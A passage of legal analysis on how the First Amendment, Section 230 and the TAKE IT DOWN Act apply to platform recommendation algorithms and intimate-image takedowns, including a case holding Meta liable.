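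Companies also claim First Amendment protection for their recommendations. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own content rules, much as a newspaper editor does. If a recommendation is the company's own speech, the company has a stronger claim to constitutional protection but a weaker claim to protection under Section 230, which covers content provided by someone else. Biedscheid relied on *Anderson*, which treats recommendations as the platform's own expression, when he held Meta liable, but he gave Meta the benefit of both the First Amendment and Section 230 when he decided the remedy.

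The newspaper comparison fits some recommenders better than others. The majority in *Moody* expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how people behave online. Co-engagement is close to this. When a system links two home videos because 60 accounts watched both, no editor has expressed an opinion about either video, and Meta would struggle to explain what message it meant to send. But real feeds combine such signals with content rules, so a court would have to decide what mix makes a feed expressive.

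Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform that misses the 48-hour deadline may face enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, but it is not liable for removing a lawful image in good faith. Civil-liberties groups have warned that companies will therefore remove images before checking the requests, and that people will send false requests to silence others. Supporters answer that an intimate image can spread so far in two days that later removal achieves little. Both sides are right about the incentives. A penalty for knowingly false requests, and a quick way for the uploader to contest one, would reduce this misuse without making victims wait longer.

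Restricting recommendations generally interferes with speech less than requiring removal does, because the content stays online. But a state that can make a platform recommend less of one lawful subject could try the same with another, such as abortion or gay teenagers' posts about their lives. A rule that only restricts recommending minors' accounts to adults they aren't connected to gives officials very little room to do this, because it doesn't depend on what anyone has posted.
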